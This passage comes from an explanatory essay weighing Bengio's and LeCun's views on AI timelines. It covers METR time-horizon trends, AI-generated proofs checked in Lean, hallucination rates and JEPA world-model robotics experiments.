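Growth has since sped up. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on that update, put recent growth at 10 times a year, compared with 3.3 times previously. By May the best models were becoming too capable for the test, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. On November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next version, which has much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant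 model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the latest figures, which are a horizon of about one human work week for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of 3.6 months.

### Extending the line

If the horizon was 40 hours in November 2026 and doubles every *d* months, then after *m* months it will be

40 × 2^(*m*/*d*) hours

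A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 50 work weeks, so going from a week-long horizon to a year-long one takes 5.6 doublings. GPT-5's 80 percent horizon was about 5.5 times shorter than its 50 percent horizon. If that ratio still holds, reaching a year-long horizon at 80 percent success takes another 2.5 doublings.

| Year-long tasks with | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
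|---|---|---|
| 50% success | July 2028 | March 2030 |
| 80% success | April 2029 | August 2031 |

All four dates fall within five years of November 2026, though the fourth only barely does. The trend suits Bengio's case so well because returning to the slower rate and requiring more reliability adds only about three years in total.

Forecasters who used the same trend have lately been too cautious. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports a forecast from early 2026 that the time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Claude Opus 4.6 reached roughly 12 hours within weeks, and GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a work week is at the top of the forecast range.

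Bengio and colleagues reported in 2024 that spending on training the leading models was tripling every year, that chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective a year and that training methods were becoming 2.5 times more efficient. Together, these multiply to 10.5 times more effective computing a year, which could help drive a trend like this. Spending can't triple forever. In the same paper, they wrote that companies had the cash to scale up their largest training runs by 100 to 1,000 times. Tripling every year, the runs would reach that limit in 4.2 to 6.3 years, between 2028 and 2030.

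After that, better chips and methods alone would multiply effective computing by 3.5 a year. If each doubling of the horizon requires the same multiple of effective computing, which is a guess, the doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to about 6.8, roughly what it was before 2024. *METR Time Horizons* predicted an earlier slowdown, in 2026 or 2027, because reinforcement learning would by then take up a large share of computing budgets and companies could no longer expand it so quickly. The November figures show no sign of that slowdown yet.

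### What the line leaves out

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can grade the answers. METR compares its human workers to new hires or freelancers, because someone who already knew the project would often be faster. It found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

Work outside the test gives the same impression. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

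How much this matters to Bengio's case depends on whether AI's progress on messy work is a fixed time behind its progress on tidy work or is slower. If the horizon for messy work were 100 times shorter but growing at the same rate, it would be 6.6 doublings behind, a delay of two years at the current rate and about four at the old one. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, from different starting levels, which favors a fixed delay.

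The November results support his case less well. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he was not surprised. If models have produced no useful evaluations so far, there is no trend to extend, and nobody can say whether the first good one is six months or ten years away.

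Another weakness is that METR has few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and that only 14 of METR's tasks were in that range. With 14 tasks and a true success rate of 50 percent, chance alone typically moves the result by about 13 percentage points, which corresponds to a factor of about two in the horizon on GPT-5's curve. That is a good reason to ignore small differences between models, as the critic says. It matters less for the date of human-level AI, because a factor of two is one doubling, which takes a few months.

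Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found a subtler problem. METR's curve assumes that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian dropped that assumption and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the growth up to 2024 was therefore easier to achieve than METR's curve implies. But the leading models' horizons had passed 30 minutes by early 2025, so this can't explain why growth has been faster since.

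Even a perfectly measured horizon does not measure intelligence. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no scale of AI ability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, whereas a degree always represents the same change in temperature. The horizon grows exponentially in hours but in a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and the data cannot be used to determine which is the "real" rate of progress. Forecasters can still use the chart to predict when AI will complete year-long programming tasks, but they cannot conclude from it that such an AI would be human-level.

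### How many pieces are missing

Bengio takes that step because he thinks few pieces are missing. The one he named in 2023 was deliberate reasoning, or System 2. A language model that has to answer at once is limited to something like System 1, the fast thinking people use to recognize a face or finish a familiar phrase.

OpenAI released o1, the first widely used "reasoning model", in September 2024, little more than a year after Bengio's remark. In his September 2026 post, Bengio describes how such models are trained to talk to themselves before they answer, and says the outcome "looks like reasoning". Further training of the same kind teaches models to use software tools and complete tasks in the outside world.

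Hastings-Woodhouse reports that o3, which OpenAI announced three months after o1, raised the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, from 2 to 25 percent. So one of the pieces Bengio had named turned out to be partly achievable without a new kind of network. But METR's results on judgment fit LeCun's objection that such training depends on answers a computer can check.

*A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 article by Bengio, Hendrycks and others, attempts to measure what AI still lacks. It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of human test results, and gives each one up to 10 points. A well-educated adult would score 100.

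| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points more. At that pace a model would reach 100 in early 2029, which would support a short timeline, but the gains were uneven. Reasoning about new problems rose from 0 to 7 out of 10, in line with Bengio's case. Long-term memory stayed at 0 because neither model could keep what it learned from one conversation to the next, as a new office worker can. Extrapolating from the memory scores alone would therefore predict no progress.

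Developers work around this by giving a model notes or a very long text to read before each task. Hendrycks, Bengio and their co-authors call such workarounds "contortions" that can make a system look more general than it is. An optimist would say that employers need only a good enough workaround. The scores are also from 2025 and cover no models released in 2026.

Equal weights are also a convenience. A system with 90 points and no memory might be much less useful than one with 80 points and no zeros. The list also leaves out movement and physical skill, so a perfect score would not impress LeCun, who wants a machine that can learn to drive in 20 hours. But the table is useful because it turns "something is missing" into a claim that people can check. If memory stays near zero for several more years while everything else improves, Bengio's view that the missing pieces are few and close will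 seem much less plausible.

### Preparing without a date

Bengio thinks governments should prepare for superhuman AI even if these arguments don't persuade them that it is near, because nobody can show that it is far away. In a 2025 essay for TIME, he compared AI development to driving up an unfamiliar mountain road in thick fog, with loved ones in the car and no guardrails. A driver in that situation has reason to slow down even without knowing where the cliff is.

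In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio describes how to estimate the risk of a catastrophe when nobody knows the probabilities involved. A catastrophe requires several things to happen, so one multiplies their probabilities. Since experts disagree about each, one should calculate the product for a spread of opinions, for example from a poll, and then average the results. The two steps might be that superhuman AI arrives within ten years and that people then lose control of it. If half the experts give each step 80 percent and half give each 10 percent, the products are 64 percent and 1 percent, which average about 32 percent. Averaging the estimates for each step before multiplying gives only 20 percent, because it ignores that the experts who think one step is likely also think the other is.

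The average risk estimate can be well above zero even if most experts are not worried. If nine in ten experts put the risk at zero and the tenth puts it at 30 percent, the average is 3 percent. Bengio told 80000_Hours (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, that even a 1 percent chance of something "really, really bad" is unacceptable to him.

Critics compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a tiny chance of infinite reward outweighs any sacrifice. Such reasoning can justify almost anything, since anyone can invent a disaster and demand that others prepare for it. Bengio rejects the comparison in his 2024 post. The comparison would be fair if the probability were one in a billion and purely imagined, but a few percent, based on the opinions of people who build the systems, is the kind of risk people routinely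 insure against. The poll is still a weak point, because its result depends on who is asked, and a few very worried experts can raise the average a lot.

Whether to prepare now also depends on the downsides of preparing. Bengio and colleagues write that the costs of being unprepared "far outweigh those of premature preparation". This is easy to accept for inexpensive measures, such as more research on how to test AI systems, but harder to accept for a long halt to development, which could delay new medicines by years and would have been pointless if superhuman AI turned out to be 40 years away. LeCun's comparison with turbojets in 1930 also applies here, since early safety work may be wasted on a design that nobody ends up using. Bengio and colleagues partly allow for this by proposing measures that become stricter only as AI reaches set levels of ability.

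Preparation also takes time. If good laws and safety methods take 15 years to develop, and superhuman AI arrives in 2041, then work on them has to start in 2026. A person can therefore think LeCun is probably right about the next decade and still agree with Bengio about what to do now. Only someone confident that superhuman AI will arrive much later than 2041 would have no reason to start now, and LeCun has not claimed that confidence.

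## Whether language models can do more than rework human knowledge

Bengio's argument requires that language models, or systems built on them, can find things no person has written down. 박 reported that LeCun, in Seoul, accepted this only for mathematics and software development.

He said this six days after OpenAI published AI solutions to hundreds of open problems in mathematics. LeCun concedes a lot by making this exception, because his general arguments, such as the one about accumulating errors, apply to any long text, including a proof, where one wrong step can invalidate the whole. If language models can produce new proofs, nothing in the way they generate text rules out discovery. LeCun is left with the narrower claim that models discover things only in subjects where knowledge consists of symbols and a computer can check the answer. Most of what people know lies outside those subjects,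 so the claim is still broad, but evidence can count against it.

### The discoveries of 2026

On May 20, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A ten-by-ten grid with unit spacing, for example, has 180 such pairs. Erdős thought the maximum number could never grow much faster than *n*, meaning that for every ε above zero it would stay below *n*^(1+ε) once *n* is large enough. The model showed that this fails for some fixed ε. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, calls this the first somewhat famous problem that a language model resolved. No computer had checked the argument at the time. According to *Who verifies the verifier?*, nine experts spent a weekend reading about a hundred pages and then vouched for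 it.

In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture was, roughly, that if a polynomial formula for moving points around can be undone near every point, then another polynomial formula undoes it everywhere. A colleague had suggested the problem, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

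OpenAI's release of October 6 was far larger, with 722 papers on 372 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems and claimed full solutions to 63 percent of the 372. That is about 6 percent of the problems the model tried. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others. People contributed little beyond choosing the problems. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

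One of the October papers proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that are too hard to solve exactly. For example, a teacher might want to split a class into two teams so that as many feuding pairs as possible are on different teams. An efficient method from the 1990s always separates at least 87.8 percent of the largest possible number of pairs. The conjecture implies that no efficient method can guarantee more unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed out a milestone result of their own when they heard rumors of the AI proof.

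Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked toward a proof for many years. In *The Mathocalypse*, her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), quotes her first impression that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code here is a way of writing information with enough redundancy that spot checks reveal errors. She was writing in text messages over a single evening, but few people were better placed to recognize a construction from the literature, and she did not recognize this one. Other papers in the release look less original. As Leech and colleagues point out, an important one on the Riemann zeta function presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

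The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about how regularly the prime numbers occur. If each whole number *x* had a chance of 1/ln(*x*) of being prime, there would be about 78,630 primes below a million. There are 78,498, about 130 fewer. The hypothesis implies that the error for numbers up to *n* never grows much faster than √*n*, which is 1,000 when *n* is a million. An equivalent statement is that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line.

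In August, a research version of Claude tried to prove the hypothesis and failed. But according to Anthropic, it raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. It tried 650 ideas that didn't work, while its human supervisors did little more than encourage it. The number theorist James Maynard told Scientific American that there was "no pathway" from such approaches to the full hypothesis.

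On November 20, Alpöge released a full proof that took a different route. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he planned to combine two quite different ideas from a simpler setting and found the right place to apply them. He says Claude then "far outpaced" him, with dozens of steps that he found astonishing. This is his own account, and he works for the company that makes Claude.

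Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of another famous conjecture, VP ≠ VNP. The conjecture is, roughly, that some easily defined quantities take an unmanageable number of additions and multiplications to compute. Aaronson (2026) notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that computer scientists have treated it as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s.

### What a machine-checked proof establishes

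Alpöge published his proof as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by a fixed rule from axioms or earlier results. To show that the sum of two even numbers is even, a person writes them as 2*a* and 2*b* and observes that 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*). In Lean, the proof must also contain the rule that permits this last step, and the program checks that the rule applies. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how this spares mathematicians from repeatedly checking the same argument.

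In September, OpenAI released a 166-page paper on the equations of fluid flow. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that translating it into Lean would take 132,800 hours of human work. OpenAI did the translation in 17 hours. It may have run many computers at once, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the time saved is still very large.

The groups that maintain Lean and its library, Mathlib, spent a day on Alpöge's code. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they list four things they confirmed:

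- Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted earlier, is the right one.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it.
- The theorem the code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several independently written checkers accept the proof.

The last check guards against bugs in Lean, which have in the past let through proofs that 0 = 1 (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). A false proof would now pass only if every checker had a bug at once, and two of them come with a mathematical proof that they cannot accept a false result. So the Riemann hypothesis is true, even though nobody yet understands why the proof works.

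Lean's check applies only to the formal statement. If a library defined "prime" as "odd" by mistake, Lean would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. The check also doesn't cover a paper published alongside the code. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarizes an analysis that found that the Lean proof and the written proof in OpenAI's September result do not correspond. In the October release, 42 percent of the problems had complete Lean proofs, but four days later nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

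### How much of this is new

Lean cannot detect whether a correct proof consists entirely of other people's ideas. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, gives much of the credit for the Riemann proof to Alpöge. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026), he argues that current AI could not have done it alone and that a brilliant mathematician steered the work for months. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, is unsure how to treat such a collaboration. Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, quotes its president as saying that the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

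Marcus is probably right about that proof, but human guidance can't explain Claude's August result or the October results, most of which needed only one prompt.

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight they can share, and that the AI proofs do not. The Riemann proof is certainly hard to learn from. A written version would run to about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. This is a good reason to doubt how much mathematics has gained so far, but it does not support LeCun's view, because a model that only replayed human knowledge should produce arguments that human experts find familiar.

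In a March interview that Williams quotes, before the proof existed, Terence Tao said mathematicians were "pretty sure" it would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas nobody had linked. Alpöge's account fits the second description. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, so it also reuses an enormous amount of human work, as human mathematicians do. If finding a new connection between old ideas counts as reworking existing knowledge, then so does most human research, and LeCun's distinction doesn't separate language models from most human researchers.

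A narrower version of his claim holds up better. IT之家 connects his view with a paper by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, who argues that language models lack the creative leap of human genius. People posed all the famous problems that AI solved in 2026. Answering Riemann's question is different from coming up with his idea of studying the primes through the zeros of a function. Judging whether a model has made such a leap takes longer than checking a proof, because mathematicians have to see whether a new concept turns out to be useful.

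### Why a checker makes such a difference

Automatic checking lets a model learn things that nobody has taught it. In one common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes, say, 16 attempts at a problem, and a checker scores each as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then computes

adjustment = score of the attempt − average score of the group

If two attempts succeed, the average is 0.125. The two correct attempts get an adjustment of +0.875 and the other 14 get −0.125. The algorithm changes the network's weights to make the steps in the correct attempts more likely and the steps in the others less likely. If all 16 fail, every adjustment is zero and the model learns nothing, so the problems have to be hard but sometimes solvable. As the model improves, it begins to solve problems it always failed before, and these become useful for training. People only need to state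 the problems in a form the checker can handle, without knowing the answers.

Harder problems need a more accurate checker. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is right, and the checker approves every right answer but also 5 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it will approve one right answer and about 50 wrong ones, so training will mostly reward mistakes that look convincing. Lean almost never approves a wrong proof, but a person or another AI judging business plans would probably approve more than 5 percent of the bad ones.

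Marcus concludes that methods built on formal checking will help biology, business or robotics much less than they have helped mathematics. He compares the Riemann proof to the 1997 victory of the chess computer Deep Blue, which did not generalize to much else. The new systems are more general than this comparison implies, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while the same Claude models also write software and answer legal questions. But he may still be right that they will perform exceptionally only in fields where answers can be formally checked.

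Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, sees the Riemann proof as a sign of great danger, but he nearly agrees with Marcus about which kinds of task the methods suit. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Yudkowsky and Marcus mainly disagree about how much that covers, and Yudkowsky thinks it includes the work of improving AI.

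The October papers offer a small test of whether skill at work a computer can check carries over to other work. Writing a valid proof and explaining it clearly are closely related, but a computer can grade only the proof. OpenAI's model produced a valid proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which specialists had failed to find for over 20 years. Moshkovitz found the explanation so badly written that she could not read it without AI help. That suggests limited transfer, though OpenAI may have put little effort into readability. Another OpenAI model, Astra, did give a reasonable answer when she asked what one part of the proof guaranteed, combining claims from all over the paper. METR found that none of the AI evaluations designed by leading models were useful, which also suggests that progress is slower on work a computer can't check.

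### Guessing

LeCun can also point to how often models make things up. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks them difficult factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" measures how often a model that fails to answer correctly gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it does not know. In November 2026, the firm reported a rate of 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*). In October, it reported 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*).

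In mathematics, Lean rejects a wrong guess and only some computing time is lost, but a wrong guess about a drug interaction may reach a patient. Rates above 50 percent are therefore a serious obstacle to discovery in fields without a checker, because someone has to sort the few good ideas from many confident errors. Still, the spread from 4 to 59 percent shows that predicting the next token doesn't make guessing unavoidable, and developers can evidently train a model to guess much less. The rate doesn't measure knowledge, however, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

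### A result that would decide the question

LeCun was unmoved by the Riemann proof. Imperatrice (2026), in *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »*, reports his joke that an AI that still can't drive is a funny sort of superintelligence. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains about skeptics who respond to every advance by demanding a different one. LeCun has used the driving example for years, so it is not a new demand, but he has changed his position since 2019 by making an exception for mathematics and software. If both sides agreed on a test in advance, it would be harder for either to reinterpret the result.

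A good test would use a field where checking an idea takes weeks of laboratory work, so that a model could not succeed by producing thousands of guesses and discarding the failures. Researchers could collect 50 unexplained observations in biology and ask both a model and a group of specialists for one explanation of each. They would record all the answers before any experiments began, and independent laboratories would test them without knowing which came from the model. If the model's explanations were confirmed as often as the specialists', and the best ones appeared nowhere in the earlier literature, LeCun would have to extend his exception to experimental science. If the model did no better than a careful search of published papers, while later models kept proving theorems, the evidence would support the boundary he drew in Seoul.

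## Whether general intelligence needs an understanding of the physical world

An AI could explain biology experiments as well as specialists and still be unable to pick up a test tube. LeCun thinks this inability reveals a basic lack of intelligence. In a July 2026 post, he argued that no robot understands the world as well as a house cat, and that no car learns to drive in a few hours the way a teenager does.

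Bengio's 2025 definition of AGI leaves out physical skill, so he and LeCun disagree much more about whether AI's gap in physical skill matters than about whether it exists.

### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Researchers use the term Moravec's paradox for the broader pattern that tasks easy for people are often hard for machines, and vice versa.

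Moravec attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is very recent. People find walking easy because highly developed parts of the brain control it unconsciously, so how hard a task feels is a poor guide to how much computation it needs.

Another explanation is a shortage of data. The internet contains millions of computer programs but almost no record of the forces a person's fingers apply when buttoning a shirt. Physical practice is also slower, because a person has to clean up when a robot drops a glass, whereas a model can write a million faulty programs overnight with little harm.

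These explanations suggest different timelines. If robots mainly lack data, companies can collect more of it and progress could be fast. If evolution gave animals a way of learning that current networks lack, more data may not help much, and researchers will need the new ideas LeCun expects.

The paradox is also less general than it seems, because people remember the surprising cases. Reading printed letters is easy for both people and machines, and predicting earthquakes is hard for both, but people rarely cite such examples. Forecasters therefore can't use the paradox to predict which skill machines will learn next.

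### Cars and robots in 2026

Driving is the everyday physical skill that machines have learned best. In February 2026, Waymo, a sister company of Google, announced that it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas with nobody at the wheel. LeCun's joke about a superintelligence that can't drive therefore needs some qualification, but his complaint about learning still holds, because no company has taught a car to drive with anything like 20 hours of practice. A 17-year-old who practices for that long covers perhaps 600 miles. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a driver, about 200,000 times as far. Much of that was ordinary passenger service, so the ratio does not measure how much practice the software needed.

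At 16 waking hours a day, though, a 17-year-old has already had almost 100,000 hours to learn how things move. Driving lessons only teach the teenager to apply that knowledge using a steering wheel and pedals. LeCun wants machines to learn in the same order, first by watching the world and then by practicing each skill briefly.

Factories use far more robots than homes do. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024, but most of them repeat movements that engineers programmed for one spot on a production line. Homes are harder for robots because every kitchen is different. When the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot in October 2025, it planned to have employees steer the robot remotely through chores it had not learned. Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, said in August 2026 that the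 biggest bottleneck was how poorly robots generalized to new situations, according to a report carried by Sina.

Many developers are trying to solve this with vision-language-action models. They take a network already trained on text and images and train it further on recordings of people operating robots by remote control. The network then turns camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", into motor commands. In 2025 Physical Intelligence showed robots controlled by its model π0.5 cleaning kitchens and bedrooms in homes outside the training data. If such models become reliable in unfamiliar homes, language models will have been a useful step toward physical skill, although LeCun considers them a dead end.

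A person controlling the robot remotely, looking through its cameras, can do these tasks with the same arms and grippers, so the hardware is good enough for them. That supports LeCun's view that the software lacks something people have.

### V-JEPA 2 on real robots

LeCun's own approach, which predicts summaries of what a camera will see, was used on real robots in 2025. In *V-JEPA 2*, a project LeCun took part in at Meta, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, about ten times as long as a 17-year-old has been awake. They then kept the encoder fixed and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. The recordings included failed attempts and had no labels for what the arm was supposed to do.

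The researchers tested the system on arms of the same type in two laboratories that did not appear in the recordings. They gave it a photograph of the goal, such as a cup in the gripper. The system sampled 800 candidate movements and used the world model to predict the result of each. It kept the candidates whose predicted summaries came closest to the summary of the goal photograph, sampled new ones near them, and repeated this ten times. The robot then made the chosen movement, took a new picture and planned again.

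The table gives success rates for objects the system had not practiced with, averaged over ten trials in each laboratory. Octo is an older model that learns by imitating demonstrations.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
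| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

These are good results for 62 hours of robot data, especially since Octo's developers had trained it on more than a million robot recordings before Assran and colleagues trained it further on the same collection that V-JEPA 2 used. But V-JEPA 2 still falls far short of a cat or a toddler. It failed to grasp a box three times out of four, and a toddler would rarely fail that often. It picked up and placed the box more reliably than it grasped it alone, possibly because the researchers supplied extra photographs of the intermediate stages.

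A second comparison tested LeCun's claim that predicting every detail of a video is wasteful. Cosmos, a video generator from the chipmaker Nvidia, took four minutes to plan each movement and never picked up and placed an object. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds per movement and, in the same laboratory, picked up and placed the cup in 80 percent of attempts and the box in 50 percent. This supports LeCun's claim, but nobody had reported using Cosmos to control a robot before, and a version designed for the job might do better.

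Even at 16 seconds per movement, the 18 movements allowed for picking up and placing an object take almost five minutes. The researchers also had to try several camera positions before finding one that worked.

The system needed the intermediate photographs because it could not plan far ahead. Even with only ten options for each movement, there are 10¹⁸ possible sequences of 18 movements. Assran and colleagues also report that errors accumulate as the model bases new predictions on its earlier ones. LeCun makes the same objection to language models, so it is a reason to prefer his approach only if world models turn out to be better at correcting such errors.

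V-JEPA 2's predictions about people were also short-range. The test was to predict, from a video of someone cooking, the action that would begin one second later. The correct action was among the model's top five predictions about 40 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the best earlier system, and accuracy fell for predictions further ahead.

### More reliable training, and a test against rivals

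In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) compare the usual safeguards against collapsed summaries to a game of Whac-A-Mole. They prove that, for a broad range of later uses, the summaries should form a cloud that is densest in the middle and equally wide in every direction. Their method measures the cloud along many random directions and penalizes any departure from a bell curve. It takes about 50 lines of code and has one setting to adjust.

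A network trained this way on the ImageNet collection of photographs classified 79 percent of test images correctly. Assran and colleagues measured 86 to 88 percent for leading image encoders, but those were trained on more data and paired with a more powerful classifier. LeJEPA did better than such general encoders on a specialized collection of galaxy images when it was trained directly on that collection. It makes JEPAs easier to train, and its experiments did not involve robots.

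In *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) used the method in a small model for controlling robots. The model reached the goal 93.5 percent of the time in ten simulated tasks, compared with 50.9 percent for an earlier JEPA. When they moved the goal 100 steps away in four of the tasks, its success rate fell to 46.2 percent, and the earlier model's was 10.9 percent.

They also compared it on a real robot with π0.5 and Diffusion Policy, which imitates demonstrations by gradually turning random numbers into a sequence of movements. All the models learned from the same demonstrations. The table shows how many of 30 attempts at each task succeeded.

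| Method | Pick and place | Push a block | Stack tape rolls | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 19 | 16 | 0 | 39% |
| LeWAM using V-JEPA 2.1 | 15 | 12 | 5 | 36% |
| LeWAM | 16 | 8 | 6 | 33% |
| π0.5 | 14 | 3 | 9 | 29% |

With 90 attempts per method, chance alone typically moves the difference between two methods by about seven percentage points, so the overall results do not show that any method is best. LeWAM needed about one-thirteenth as much computation as π0.5 for each sequence of movements, but so did Diffusion Policy, which has no world model.

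The test also left out planning, the most important part of LeCun's theory. In simulation, LeWAM used its world model to compare possible plans, but on the real robot it produced movements directly. So the experiment shows that a JEPA can learn useful summaries for a robot, but not that planning with a world model works better than imitation.

### Larger models and longer plans

Language models improved so quickly partly because developers could predict how much a larger model would gain. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, looked for the same pattern in world models. They trained models with 22 million to 8 billion weights on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. The prediction error followed the formula

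error = *A* × *C*^(*α* − *γ* ln *C*) + *E*

where *C* is the amount of computing used in training and *E* is the error that no amount of computing removes. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. If *γ* were zero, every tenfold increase in computing would shrink the rest of the error by the same fraction. The *γ* term lets that fraction change as models grow.

Models with lower prediction error planned better, both in simulation and on a real arm. In object-handling tasks, models with fewer than 2 billion weights often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object, while larger ones kept it closed. Only models trained with more than 10²² arithmetic operations solved the harder object tasks in simulation. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, some 2,000 times that threshold, so developers could train far larger world models with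 the computers they already have. They may run out of robot recordings before they run out of computing power.

French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) presents RoboJEPA as a project of AMI Labs, LeCun's company, but the RoboJEPA paper describes it as work done at Meta. AMI researchers, including LeCun, contributed to *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), which addresses planning at several levels, as for a trip to Paris. LeCun called this problem unsolved in 2024. H-JEPA learns a stack of world models, each predicting further ahead than the one below. The top level plans toward the goal, and its first predicted state becomes the goal for the next level down.

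In a simulated maze, a four-legged creature reached its destination 18 percent of the time with one level and 73 percent with three. The higher levels tracked the creature's location and discarded the position of its legs. Nobody had programmed that distinction, which LeCun had hoped such a system would learn.

The method does not work everywhere yet. Adding a third level made results worse in a block-pushing task, probably because the recordings were too short to provide enough training examples. In the object-handling tasks, the higher levels dropped little detail. Zhang and colleagues also tried the method on recordings from real robots but did not have a robot carry out the plans. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) points out that in such stacks, a bad plan at the top sends every level below it toward the wrong goal.

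Each level's steps were twice as long as those of the level below, and the deepest stack had four levels, so its longest step was eight times as long as its shortest. A trip to Paris requires a much wider range. A step of an hour is 14,400 times as long as a movement of a quarter of a second, a difference of about 14 doublings.

World models also have trouble when conditions change. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that research from LeCun's circle in May found that current models are still brittle. In November, NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) described a system, developed with LeCun, that adjusts its world model during planning if the lighting changes or an object weighs less than expected. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of the field, one JEPA that allows for several possible futures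 has been tested only in theory and in toy experiments.

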